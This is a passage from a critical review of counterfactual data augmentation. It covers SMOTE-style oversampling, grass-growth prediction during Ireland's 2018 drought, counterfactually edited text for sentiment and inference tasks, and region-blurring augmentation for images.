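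Another recent method, Counterfactual SMOTE, comes from Fernando Bação and Gonçalo Almeida. According to their institute, NOVA IMS, it reduces false negatives in the detection of rare diseases by up to 34%. This is the best case, and it doesn't show an improvement without the corresponding number of false alarms, because any classifier can miss fewer sick patients by labeling more people as sick.

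Counterfactual explanations might also help with imbalance by revealing the accidental cues a model relies on. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) argue that a rare class makes it easier for a model to rely on such cues. If most of the bank's 50 defaulters happened to apply at the same branch, for example, a model might learn to predict default for applicants from that branch. They use counterfactual explanations to find and remove these cues, and describe the resulting performance as competitive on three datasets.

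### Does balancing the classes help at all?

A counterfactual method that beats SMOTE may still not beat a well-used model trained on the original data, because SMOTE helped little or not at all in these studies. In Temraz and Keane's experiment, it raised the random forest's average AUC by only 0.005. With logistic regression the average gain was 0.006, all of it from one dataset with 17 minority instances. On the other 24 datasets, SMOTE slightly lowered the average. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, SMOTE and ADASYN never did better than no augmentation and usually did worse.

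Balancing also distorts the predicted probabilities. *Unbalanced Classes*, a guide for users of the statistical language R, objects that balancing changes the class probabilities, which the model uses to make predictions.

The size of the distortion is easy to work out when the bank balances its data by copying. Going from 50 defaulters to 1,000 multiplies the odds of default by 20 for every kind of borrower. If the true risk is p, a model that fits the balanced data perfectly will predict

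p* = 20p / (20p + 1 − p).

A borrower with a 1% risk of default gets a prediction of 17%, one with a 5% risk gets 51%, and one with a 10% risk gets 69%. The borrowers stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change and can't be used to detect these overestimates.

When the added rows are copies, the bank can correct the predicted odds by dividing them by 20. No single factor works for CFA, because most of its artificial defaulters are more like people who repaid than like real defaulters. The distortion therefore differs between borrowers, and the bank can correct it only by comparing the predictions with real outcomes.

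The formula also shows that a 50% threshold on the balanced data corresponds to a true risk of 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The bank could therefore make the same decisions without copying, by training on the original data and refusing anyone whose predicted risk is above 4.8%. This threshold is right if a missed defaulter costs 20 times as much as a wrongly refused borrower. If a missed defaulter costs only five times as much, the threshold should be 1 in 6, or 16.7%, and exact balancing makes the bank refuse too many borrowers.

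*Unbalanced Classes* likewise favours using the estimated probabilities over balancing the data. It adds that the original class proportions may also be wrong, because of how the sample was collected or because conditions have since changed. For example, a bank whose records come from a recession has this problem whether or not it adds artificial rows.

### Controls for a sound test

A researcher should set the test rows aside first. The native pairs, the matching tolerance, any noise filter and any model that checks labels should come from the training rows alone, and the test set should keep its real class proportions. With 17 minority instances, each of five folds has only three or four, so the researcher also needs to repeat the split many times and report how much the scores vary. Rerunning CFA on Temraz and Keane's datasets under these conditions would take fairly little work, since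 the data are public.

The tests should also include two stronger versions of the unaugmented model. One should give each minority instance a larger weight in training, which has much the same effect as copying it. If CFA does no better than this, its invented feature values haven't helped. The other should keep the original weights but use a threshold chosen on part of the training data. This matters most for F1 and recall, because at the usual threshold of 50% an unaugmented model may predict hardly any minority cases. An oversampling method then gets credit for an improvement that a different threshold would also have produced.

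Another comparison would test the idea behind CFA by copying values from a randomly chosen minority instance instead of the nearest pair's minority member, while keeping the number of new rows and changed features constant. If the scores stayed the same, the native pairs would not explain the method's success.

The result also depends on the classifier. In Temraz and Keane's tests, SMOTE raised the score of k-nearest neighbours by 0.028 on average, but that of the random forest, which started higher, by only 0.005. A gain for a weak classifier may disappear with a better one, so a test should include a strong model for tables, such as well-tuned boosted trees.

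Finally, the predicted risks should be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the borrowers given a 10% risk should default. Statisticians check this by grouping real test cases by predicted risk and counting the outcomes in each group. A bank needs calibration if it sets interest rates by predicted risk, but not if it only ranks applicants.

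## Predicting grass growth in a drought year

CFA began with a farming problem. Most Irish dairy cows graze outdoors, so each week farmers have to work out whether their grass will last. If it won't, they have to buy feed, which costs much more than grass. Teagasc, Ireland's agricultural research agency, runs PastureBase Ireland, an online tool that helps with this budgeting. Over 6,000 of the country's roughly 18,000 dairy farmers use it.

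Kenny, Ruelle and colleagues, in *Predicting Grass Growth for Sustainable Dairy Farming*, predicted the coming week's growth from the farmers' entries. Each instance describes one farm in one week, including the time of year, the weather and the recent growth. The model finds the most similar past instances and averages the growth that followed them, in kilograms of dry matter per hectare per day ("kg" from here on). Kenny and colleagues considered an average error of 10 kg or less good enough, and their best version reached 8.6 kg on data from 2013 to 2017. They hoped that even in a changing climate, the historical record would always contain a case that gave accurate predictions.

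In the cold spring of 2018, grass grew by an average of 9.2 kg a day up to mid-April, compared with a five-year average of 16.2 kg (Irish Farmers Journal, 2018). Between late May and mid-July, 21 weather stations recorded absolute drought (at least 15 days in a row with almost no rain), according to Newstalk's *Summer 2018 was one of the hottest and driest on record* (2018). On 10 July, Teagasc's *Grass10 Weekly Update* (2018) put average growth at 29 kg, slightly less than the 32 kg the herds needed. Kenny and colleagues give about 100 kg as normal for July.

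### Extreme weather as the minority class

Temraz and colleagues suspected that the model had too few examples of extreme weather to learn from. Because growth is a number rather than a class, they used the weather to divide the instances into two classes, normal and extreme. For each week of the year, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of temperature, rainfall and solar radiation. An instance counts as extreme if any of the three is more than two standard deviations from its mean for that week. The training data, from 2013 to 2016, contain 32,719 normal instances and 3,810 extreme ones, an imbalance ratio of about 8.5. CFA can then use a normal instance and a similar extreme one as a template.

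In the bank example, the class was also the outcome to be predicted. Here the outcome is grass growth, so a program can check a new instance's class from its weather, but the growth figure may still be wrong. The published steps don't specify the figure's source. One example in the 2021 paper turns a normal instance into one with very strong sun and very little growth, so growth seems to be among the copied values. If so, CFA assumes that one farm's grass would have grown as slowly as another's in the same weather.

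The two-standard-deviation rule is also poorly suited to drought. Suppose rainfall in a certain week averages 20 mm, with a standard deviation of 12 mm. The lower limit is then −4 mm, so a week with no rain counts as normal. Weekly rainfall often varies this much, so most of the rainfall extremes are probably wet weeks. The rule is also applied to each week separately, while a drought builds up over many weeks. Under this rule, 12% of the 2018 instances were extreme, compared with 16% of those from 2013.

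Data cleaning may also have removed some of the drought data. Kenny and colleagues had filtered out farmers' mistakes by comparing reported growth with careful measurements from 1982 to 2010, but this could also remove accurate reports that grass had stopped growing in July. They later reported in *Bayesian Case-Exclusion and Personalized Explanations for Sustainable Dairy Farming* that the excluded outliers were useful for predicting growth in the summer of 2018. Temraz and colleagues still discarded about half of the original 138,970 instances as noise, and don't report how many of these came from farms where growth had stopped.

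### A narrow test in 2021

Temraz and colleagues first removed all 3,810 real extremes from the training data to check how much they mattered. The average error for 2018 rose from 20.55 kg to 20.63 kg, a tiny increase that is statistically significant because there were nearly 15,000 test instances. Even if the whole increase came from the 1,736 extreme test instances, the average error on those would have risen by only 0.7 kg.

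They then compared three small training sets of 2,500 instances each. One contained real extreme instances from native counterfactual pairs, another contained artificial ones made by DiCE, and the third contained artificial ones made by CFA. They also tried adding CFA's instances to the full training data. The table gives the average errors in kg for the three months of 2018 with the most unusual weather.

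| Month | Real extremes only | DiCE only | CFA only | All real data | All real data plus CFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40.2 | 35.9 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| July | 30.0 | 25.6 | 23.4 | 30.3 | 29.9 |
| October | 33.0 | 22.7 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 16.3 |

CFA's instances gave better predictions than the real extremes in all three months, and the lowest error of the three small sets in five of the nine months tested. But a farmer would want a model that uses all the data. Adding CFA's instances to the full data reduced the error in three of the nine months, by at most 0.4 kg, and increased it in the other six.

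The July results are odd because the model predicted better with CFA's 2,500 instances alone than with all 36,529 real ones, yet nearly all of that advantage disappeared when Temraz and colleagues combined the two sets. The model averages the 30 most similar instances, and in the combined data most of those were presumably real.

In their 2025 paper on CFA-SMOTE, Temraz and Keane call the earlier comparison "a very circumscribed test" because it left out the rest of the dataset. They add that all indications pointed to minimal improvement overall.

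### Twelve versions of one dataset

In the 2025 study, Temraz and Keane used the same training years and made 12 versions of the data, with imbalance ratios from 1.5 to 163.5. They raised the ratio by removing only extreme instances, at random, until 200 of them were left, and lowered it by removing only normal ones. They then used each method to make the two classes equal in size and predicted growth in 2018.

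They compared CFA-SMOTE with SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE and two other methods. Geometric-SMOTE creates new instances within a "safe" region around each real minority instance. DiCE-SMOTE, which Temraz and Keane devised for the comparison, uses DiCE to turn each normal instance into an extreme one and then interpolates between the results. These are the average errors for March 2018 in five of the 12 versions:

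| Method | Ratio 163.5 | Ratio 32.7 | Ratio 8.5 (full data) | Ratio 3.9 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 38.6 | 39.9 | 44.7 | 34.8 | 39.7 |
| SMOTE | 35.2 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Borderline-SMOTE | 34.5 | 35.8 | 38.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Geometric-SMOTE | 29.3 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 33.0 | 37.6 |
| DiCE-SMOTE | 43.0 | 41.1 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
| CFA-SMOTE | 24.9 | 23.9 | 34.8 | 34.1 | 36.8 |

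CFA-SMOTE clearly outperforms the other methods when extreme instances are very rare. Averaged over the four versions with ratios above 50, it reduced the error by 14.5 kg in March, 3.6 kg in July and 7.7 kg in October compared with no augmentation. Over the four versions with ratios below 4, the reductions were only 1.5, 0.1 and 1.5 kg. But on the full training data, which a farmer's model would use, Geometric-SMOTE had the lowest error in all three months.

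Temraz and Keane tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats the 12 versions as separate observations. CFA-SMOTE was significantly better than no augmentation in all three months. It was significantly better than Geometric-SMOTE in March (p = 0.020) but not in July (p = 0.569) or October (p = 0.129), and it fell just short of significance against SMOTE in July.

The significance test assumes independent observations, but eight of the versions share all their normal instances, the other four share all their extreme ones, and all 12 make predictions for the same farms in the same year. Even the significant results are therefore weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. They also don't show whether the method would work in another dry year, since the test data include only one.

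At a ratio of 18.1, Geometric-SMOTE's error in July was 50.1 kg, compared with 22 to 24 kg at the next ratio on either side. Without the results at that ratio, CFA-SMOTE's average lead over Geometric-SMOTE in July shrinks from 2.8 kg to 0.6 kg. Temraz and Keane don't give results for repeated random samples, which would show whether such outliers are common.

Temraz and Keane report that augmentation made no difference in months with normal weather, though they don't print those figures. The lack of benefit would be acceptable if augmentation did no harm, but in the 2021 test, adding CFA's instances slightly increased the error in most months.

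### Was a shortage of extremes the problem?

Training on fewer extreme instances did not make the model worse, as it should have if the model failed because it had too few of them. Without augmentation, the March error was 39.5 kg with 3,000 extreme instances and 38.6 kg with 200. The errors for July and October changed by no more than half a kilogram. With all 3,810 extremes, the model did worse in all three months than with 200. Together with the 0.08 kg difference in the 2021 study, this is good evidence that class imbalance was not the model's problem, even if CFA-SMOTE's instances helped for some other reason.

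They may have helped by lowering the predictions. In one week that spring, average growth was only 9 kg according to the Irish Farmers Journal, compared with 26 kg in the same week of the three previous years. A model can't predict 39 kg too little when so little grass is growing, so the large errors in March must have come mostly from predicting too much. Anything that lowered the predictions would have reduced those errors. A program that always predicted zero would have had an average error equal to the average growth. If growth on the test farms was close to the national figure, that error would have been smaller than CFA-SMOTE's 24.9 kg.

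The two studies also report different errors for the model without augmentation. The 2021 paper gives an error of 16.7 kg for March 2018 with all 36,529 training instances. The 2025 paper gives 44.7 kg for what appears to be the same training data and the same kind of model. The October figures are 16.0 and 33.8 kg. CFA-SMOTE's best March result in any of the 12 versions was 23.1 kg, so in March the unaugmented 2021 model did better than every augmented 2025 model. In July, however, CFA-SMOTE was clearly better than the 2021 model.

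Neither paper explains the gap. The 2025 errors without augmentation (44.7, 31.8 and 33.8 kg for the three months) look more like those of the 2021 model trained only on real extremes (40.2, 30.0 and 33.0 kg). The later study may also have predicted from the extreme class alone, though it describes no such step. The improvement over "no augmentation" in 2025 may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline.

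### Why did DiCE-SMOTE do so badly?

DiCE-SMOTE increased the error at every ratio below 4, often by more than 20 kg. At those ratios, its average error in the July tests was 48 to 55 kg, about twice that of the model without augmentation. Temraz and Keane warned in 2021 that a search that alters features blindly might fill the minority class with noise. They designed DiCE-SMOTE to isolate this difference between the two ways of making counterfactuals.

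Whether 20°C is extreme depends on the week, so a search can turn a normal July instance into an extreme one by changing only its date, to March. If the instance keeps its July growth, the model learns that grass can grow by 100 kg a day in March. A native pair is less likely to cause this error, because both its members are real and closely matched. Temraz and Keane don't say which features they allowed DiCE to change, so this is only a possible explanation. A user could prevent the error by holding the date fixed.

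However, noise alone doesn't explain the pattern. Balancing the classes takes about 32,500 artificial instances at a ratio of 163.5 but only about 2,200 at a ratio of 1.5, so if DiCE's instances were simply bad, they should have done the most damage at the high ratios. DiCE-SMOTE was much less harmful there, and at 81.7 it beat SMOTE in July and October. In the 2021 test, DiCE without the SMOTE stage had also done better than CFA in October.

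The comparison shows only that DiCE, as Temraz and Keane used it, was unreliable on these data, and that copying from real pairs, as CFA-SMOTE does, avoided that failure. At the low ratios where DiCE-SMOTE failed worst, CFA-SMOTE was about as good as ordinary SMOTE, not clearly better.

### Weather never yet seen

*Problem solving in agriculture*, a summary by VistaMilk, the research centre behind the project, says the project aims to handle "unprecedented" disruptions using imagined extreme cases. The 2018 drought was unprecedented in at least one long record. Noone, Murphy and Thorne (2018) ranked three-month water deficits at Phoenix Park in Dublin, and July 2018 ranked worst, just ahead of October 1995. The ten worst months go back as far as 1854, and none falls in the training years.

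CFA can't produce a worse drought than the ones in its data, even with SMOTE added, and the prediction is an average of past growth. CFA can, however, transfer recorded weather to new places. Met Éireann (2018), the Irish weather service, reported that the station with the highest average temperature in July 2018 had its warmest July since 2013. The training data therefore probably contain similar heat, which CFA could apply to farms that had only had milder summers.

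Transferring a lack of rain is harder because its effect depends on earlier rainfall. A dry week does little harm after a wet month but can stop growth after two dry months. On 10 July 2018, Teagasc put the soil moisture deficit at three to four inches of water. Neither study lists soil moisture among its features, so the model may predict the same growth for two farms with the same weather this week, even if one has parched soil. The amount of grass already on the farm gives some indirect indication of soil moisture.

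The size of the gains fits this account. The training data included a precedent for the cold spring, as there was also a fodder crisis in 2013. CFA-SMOTE improved predictions most in March and least in July, when the drought was at its worst. But the March improvement could equally come from lower growth predictions in general.

A plant growth model can be run on weather that nobody has recorded. *Integrating processed-based models and machine learning for crop yield prediction* used one to simulate potato crops, trained a neural network on the results and then adjusted the network with real observations. In simulated tests, this worked better than learning from observations alone. Plant growth models also have trouble with drought. *Simulation of grass growth and pasture yields with ModVege* (2018) tested one on Swiss grassland, and the results were less satisfactory in long dry periods.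 Kenny, Ruelle and colleagues (2024) combine a growth model with machine learning for Irish grass in *A Hybrid Model that Combines Machine Learning and Mechanistic Models*.

Researchers now have another dry summer to test on. July 2026 was Ireland's second-hottest July on record, with absolute drought at 20 weather stations, according to the Irish Farmers Journal (2026). Researchers could train one model on real data that include the 2018 drought and another on the same data plus the instances CFA-SMOTE generates. They could then compare the two models' predictions for July 2026, with every setting fixed in advance.

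## Counterfactual training data for text and images

The grass-growth studies added artificial instances because some kinds of weather were rare. With text and images, researchers usually add counterfactuals to stop a model from relying on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to its meaning. If most of the horror films in a set of reviews got bad reviews, a model may treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review. It will then do well on other reviews from the same source but may misclassify a favourable review of a horror film.

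The remedy is to edit a text so that its correct label changes, not only the model's output, and then train on both versions. Suppose that deleting "horror" from a bad review makes the model classify it as positive. The deletion is a good counterfactual explanation because it exposes the model's mistake, but the review is still negative. Adding it to the training data as a positive review would reinforce the mistake.

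### One review and its edit

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment. One reviewer complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, but left "sports movie" unchanged.

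Both versions go into the training set, one labelled negative and the other positive. Since both contain "sports", the word can't help a model tell them apart. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews of horror films are negative. If each review is paired with a version that has the opposite label and the same genre, the set contains 100 negative and 100 positive reviews of horror films, and "horror" no longer predicts the label.

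This works without anyone listing the spurious cues in advance. The editors only need to know what makes a review positive or negative, which is information the original data don't contain. Whatever they leave unchanged ends up equally common under both labels.

### Results on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They told the editors to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. An edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

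The table gives the accuracy of two models on original and edited reviews. The linear model assigns a weight to each word, and BERT is a neural network already trained on a large amount of other text. Half the reviews are positive, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
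| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The linear model trained on 1,700 original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones, and training it on 19,000 original reviews raised its accuracy to only 61%. "Horror" and "romantic" were among its most heavily weighted words. They also had large weights when the model was trained on edited reviews alone, presumably with the opposite sign, since the edits had turned most bad reviews of horror films into good ones. When the model was trained on both sets, these words no longer predicted sentiment.

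Models trained on edited reviews score high on edited test reviews partly because editors with the same instructions produced both sets. Text from other sources gives better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. The half-edited training set did better than the same number of original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter. Its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.5% on ordinary film reviews, where knowing the genre helps.

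### Results on pairs of sentences

The same researchers also edited data for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Their original pairs came from SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs whose hypotheses online workers had written. The workers' habits left cues to the label in the wording, so a model that saw only the hypothesis labelled 69% of the pairs correctly, even though the task requires both sentences.

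To break the link between these cues and the labels, editors rewrote each hypothesis twice and each premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. Each original hypothesis then appears with three premises, each with a different label, so its wording alone doesn't indicate the label. Training on the edited set, which included the originals, lowered the accuracy of a model given only the hypothesis to 44%.

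Removing that cue did not make models better at the task in general. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three kinds of training set:

- all 8,300 pairs in the edited dataset, including the 1,700 originals;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, sampled at random five times;
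- the 1,700 originals alone.

They tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task that draws its premises from ten other sources of text. Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Adding the edits therefore helped, but the same effort spent on new pairs would have helped as much. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, and they see no obvious value in paying for such edits as training data.

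One reason may be that edited pairs repeat most of the originals' wording. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size.

But lack of variety can't explain the result of one diagnostic test, which adds the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without affecting whether it is true. Adding the 6,600 edited pairs to the 1,700 original training pairs made models do worse on this test.

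### Edits that cover only some of the relevant features

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how this can happen. In one example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which changes the label from entailment to contradiction.

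The number of children matters too, because changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. But the editor didn't change "two", so it now appears once with each label, like "horror" in the reviews. The method balances every word that the editors don't change, whether the word is spurious or relevant. If they always change the verb, a model can learn to rely on the verb and ignore the number.

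Joshi and He work this out for a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed strength, plus random noise with variance 1. Some features are genuine, meaning they will still go with the label in new data, while others are spurious and will not. The squared strengths sum to 1 within each group. The editors change genuine features that make up a share *a* of that group's total squared strength, moving each to its typical value for the other label.

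If the editors change all the genuine features (*a* = 1), the model learns to ignore the spurious ones and becomes the ideal model. Otherwise it ignores the unedited genuine features as well. Its error is the average squared difference between its output and the ideal model's on data where the spurious features have become pure noise. Solving the least-squares equations gives

error without edits = 1/6,

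error with edits = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)).

With *a* = 0.8 the edits reduce the error from 0.167 to 0.056, but with *a* = 0.25 they raise it to 0.3. By these formulas, the edits increase the error when *a* is below 0.5. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, which doesn't seem to follow from their stated assumptions. Either way, editing only a small part of what matters can be worse than editing nothing.

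They found the same pattern in real data. They sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. These are its accuracies on three types of edited test pairs:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
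| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each edited set improved accuracy on its own type of edit and reduced it on the other two. A third set, in which editors replaced whole phrases, transferred better, probably because replacing a phrase can involve almost any kind of change. Accuracy on MNLI also rose as Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 pairs.

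Collecting more edits did not add enough variety. On MNLI, edited pairs gave better results than ordinary ones only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edited pairs and 59.7% with ordinary ones, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited pairs and 73.8% with ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues used no model stronger than BERT, so their gains on reviews might shrink with a newer one.

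Editors can also strengthen one spurious cue while removing another. The easiest way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is often to negate it, and "no" is among the words that Kaushik and colleagues' editors inserted most often when they turned entailment into contradiction. In the original pairs, most hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the edits increased that share. Joshi and He then tested models on two sets of pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Models trained on edited pairs scored 49.6% on one set and 55.7% on the other, while models trained on ordinary pairs scored 57.5% and 63.3%. The strengthened link between negation and contradiction probably explains the failure that Huang and colleagues saw with "and false is not true".

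### Edits written by language models

Joshi and He suggest using a generative model to propose varied edits and paying people only to label them. Language models also make edits much cheaper, which weakens the argument that the money would be better spent on new examples. However, an automated edit may not change the true label. *CORE* (2022), which retrieves text and edits it into counterfactuals, describes its own data as noisier than human edits. It also compares its counterfactuals with the same number of ordinary examples, the control that Huang and colleagues used.

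*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate counterfactual explanations in seven languages, including English and Swahili. The model writes ten versions of each text. A formula gives higher scores to versions that change the model's own prediction, change it decisively and alter little of the text. The model then trains on pairs of its best and worst versions to make it more likely to write the better kind.

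They also tested the results as training data for Google's language model Gemma3-12B on two tasks, sorting sentences into seven topics and sorting Bible verses into six. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven languages.

| Training data | Sentences | Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 49.0% |
| Original texts | 92.5% | 76.9% |
| Original texts and MACRO counterfactuals | 93.1% | 77.2% |
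| Original texts and counterfactuals from a model trained only on the best versions | 93.0% | 76.6% |
| Original texts and counterfactuals from prompting alone | 91.8% | 75.2% |

Ordinary training on the original texts accounts for nearly all the improvement. The weakest counterfactuals, made by prompting alone, lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points (0.8% and 2.2% in relative terms).

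MACRO's own gains are very small. The printed percentages are consistent with test sets of 204 sentences and 111 verses in each of seven languages. If those sizes are right, MACRO's counterfactuals led to nine more correct answers out of 1,428 for the sentences and three more out of 777 for the verses. These answers are not independent, because the seven versions of each test set are translations of the same texts. The test texts also came from the same datasets as the training texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the counterfactuals made the model less reliant on spurious cues.

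The labels are another weakness. The program added a counterfactual only if Gemma gave it the intended label, so, as with the model check for tables, a counterfactual can pass because the model mislabels it. In a German example from a smaller model, the original verse, labelled "grace", tells the Lord's servant to be gentle, able to teach and patient. The rewritten verse tells the servant to quarrel, treat everyone harshly and be intolerant. The model labelled it "faith", which few readers would.

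*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) shows that repeated rounds of augmentation, starting from very noisy edits, can converge on a dataset with much less noise. In that dataset, the intended signal still predicts the label well, while spurious signals carry less information about it. The experiments used six human-written datasets and two written by language models. After the model was trained on the augmented data, the passages its explanations picked out as reasons agreed better with those marked by human annotators. This agreement is more direct evidence about spurious cues than a higher score on ordinary test data.

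### Did the label really change?

If a program writes the edits, someone or something has to check their labels. Researchers often use a language model as the judge, either a second model or the one that wrote the edit. The label flip rate is the share of edits that the judge places in a new class. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 native English speakers. Five language models had written the counterfactuals, using two prompting methods. The table gives the flip rates for one writer and one method, with 45 texts for each task.

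| Task | People | Seven judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 80% | 31–67% |
| Sentiment of a film review | 62% | 84–93% |
| Relation between two sentences | 100% | 60–80% |

Compared with people, the judges recognised too few changes of topic and accepted too many changes of sentiment. Across the whole study, even the best judge differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average. The judges that agreed most with people tended to come from a different model family than the writer and to have no special training on the task. Judges with that training classified ordinary texts most accurately but often agreed least with people about edited ones.

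Some of the edits have no clear label. One writer, asked to turn a report on a baseball game into business news, kept the pitcher Randy Johnson and both teams but moved the game to the "National Exchange" and had Johnson strike out 14 "deals". A judge that printed its reasoning alternated between sport and business before choosing business. Such a text is probably poor training data under either label.

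The human answers are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between participants was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the sentence-pair task, participants accepted every edit from each of the five writers, and the researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. A judge could also match the human flip rate exactly and still accept different texts, because the rate is only a total.

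To test the effect on training, the researchers trained BERT models on 500 original texts, with and without one counterfactual for each text. They used counterfactuals from five writers and labels from seven judges per writer, giving 35 augmented models for each task. Nearly all of these did better on ordinary test data than the model trained without counterfactuals. For news topics, for example, accuracy rose from 76.6% to as much as 88.1%. But the augmented models had twice as many training texts, and the researchers did not compare them with a model trained on 500 more originals.

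Results were mixed when the models were tested on counterfactuals that people had labelled. On film reviews, the model trained without counterfactuals scored 51.6%. All 35 models trained with added counterfactuals did better, and the best scored 60.0%. On news topics, all 35 did worse than the model trained without counterfactuals, scoring between 23.5% and 30.1% compared with its 30.7%.

The study's results on news topics only weakly support its conclusion that judges who agree with people produce better training data. The judges trained specifically for the task usually agreed least with people, yet for all five writers, labels from one of these judges gave the highest accuracy on ordinary news stories. One possible reason is that these judges were BERT and RoBERTa models, so their labels may have suited the BERT model trained on them. The study's other recommendation, to keep people involved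 in checking the edits, is easier to defend.

### Images with the decisive regions weakened

There are two ways to break the link between a cue and a label. One is to change what the label depends on and leave the cue alone, as in the film reviews. This makes a model more sensitive to changes that should affect the label. The other is to change the cue and keep the label, which makes the model less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Kaushik and colleagues mention earlier work of this second kind, in which a program replaced "he" with "she" in the sentence "the doctor ran because he is late".

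Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use the second way for images. Their concern is that a model may recognise an object by a single part. People can recognise a swan by its head, neck or wings, but a model that depends on the neck will fail when something hides it. Their method, subset-selected counterfactual augmentation, finds the parts a model depends on and weakens them. For a photograph of a goose, it works like this:

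1. Divide the image into regions, and pick a competing class at random from those that the model scores highest after "goose", such as "coot" (a black water bird).
2. Select regions one at a time. Each new region should make the rest of the image look less like a goose and more like a coot to the model, while the selected regions by themselves still look like a goose. Stop when the model's prediction changes or after a fixed number of rounds.
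3. Fill the selected regions with a mixture of a low-detail version of the image, a blurred version and an average colour.
4. Keep the new image only if the model's lead for "goose" has shrunk but "goose" still comes first. Add it to the training data with the label "goose".

The second step searches for a change in the model's decision, but the final image keeps both its true label and the model's prediction. It is a picture of a goose that is harder to classify, not a counterfactual in the sense that the edited reviews are.

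Chen and colleagues trained three models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested the models on photographs and on two collections that show the same kinds of objects as artwork and as sketches. The table gives accuracy without and with the method.

| Model | Photographs | Artwork | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.4% → 77.1% | 31.6% → 49.7% | 33.9% → 38.0% |
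| ViT | 79.0% → 81.5% | 37.1% → 40.8% | 25.1% → 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0% → 78.9% | 36.8% → 38.4% | 25.7% → 26.8% |

Most of CLIP's 18-point gain on artwork came from the mixed filling rather than the counterfactual search. When Chen and colleagues used the search without the filling, accuracy rose only from 31.6% to 34.8%. The filling added the other 15 points. A search for regions that support the current prediction, with no competing class, reached 32.0%, so making the search counterfactual added less than three points.

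The experiments don't include a control that applies the same filling to randomly chosen regions. Blurring any part of an image forces a model to use the rest, so this control would show how much the search contributes. Training with the method takes about 54% longer than ordinary training, and random regions would need no search.

These tests also do not show that the method removes a known shortcut. The search selects whatever the model depends on most, whether or not it is part of the object. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the beach to recognise a seagull. For such a model, the search should select the beach, and blurring it should make the model rely more on the bird. But if the model already relies on the bird's beak, the same steps will blur the beak and may make the model rely more on the beach.

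A person could supply that information by outlining the bird, so that the program would blur only the area outside the outline. The test would need photographs of seagulls away from the sea and of other birds on beaches. If the model had stopped using the beach to identify seagulls, its accuracy on these photographs should rise, even if its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, as happened with film reviews.

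## Counterfactuals in training objectives, distillation and model copying

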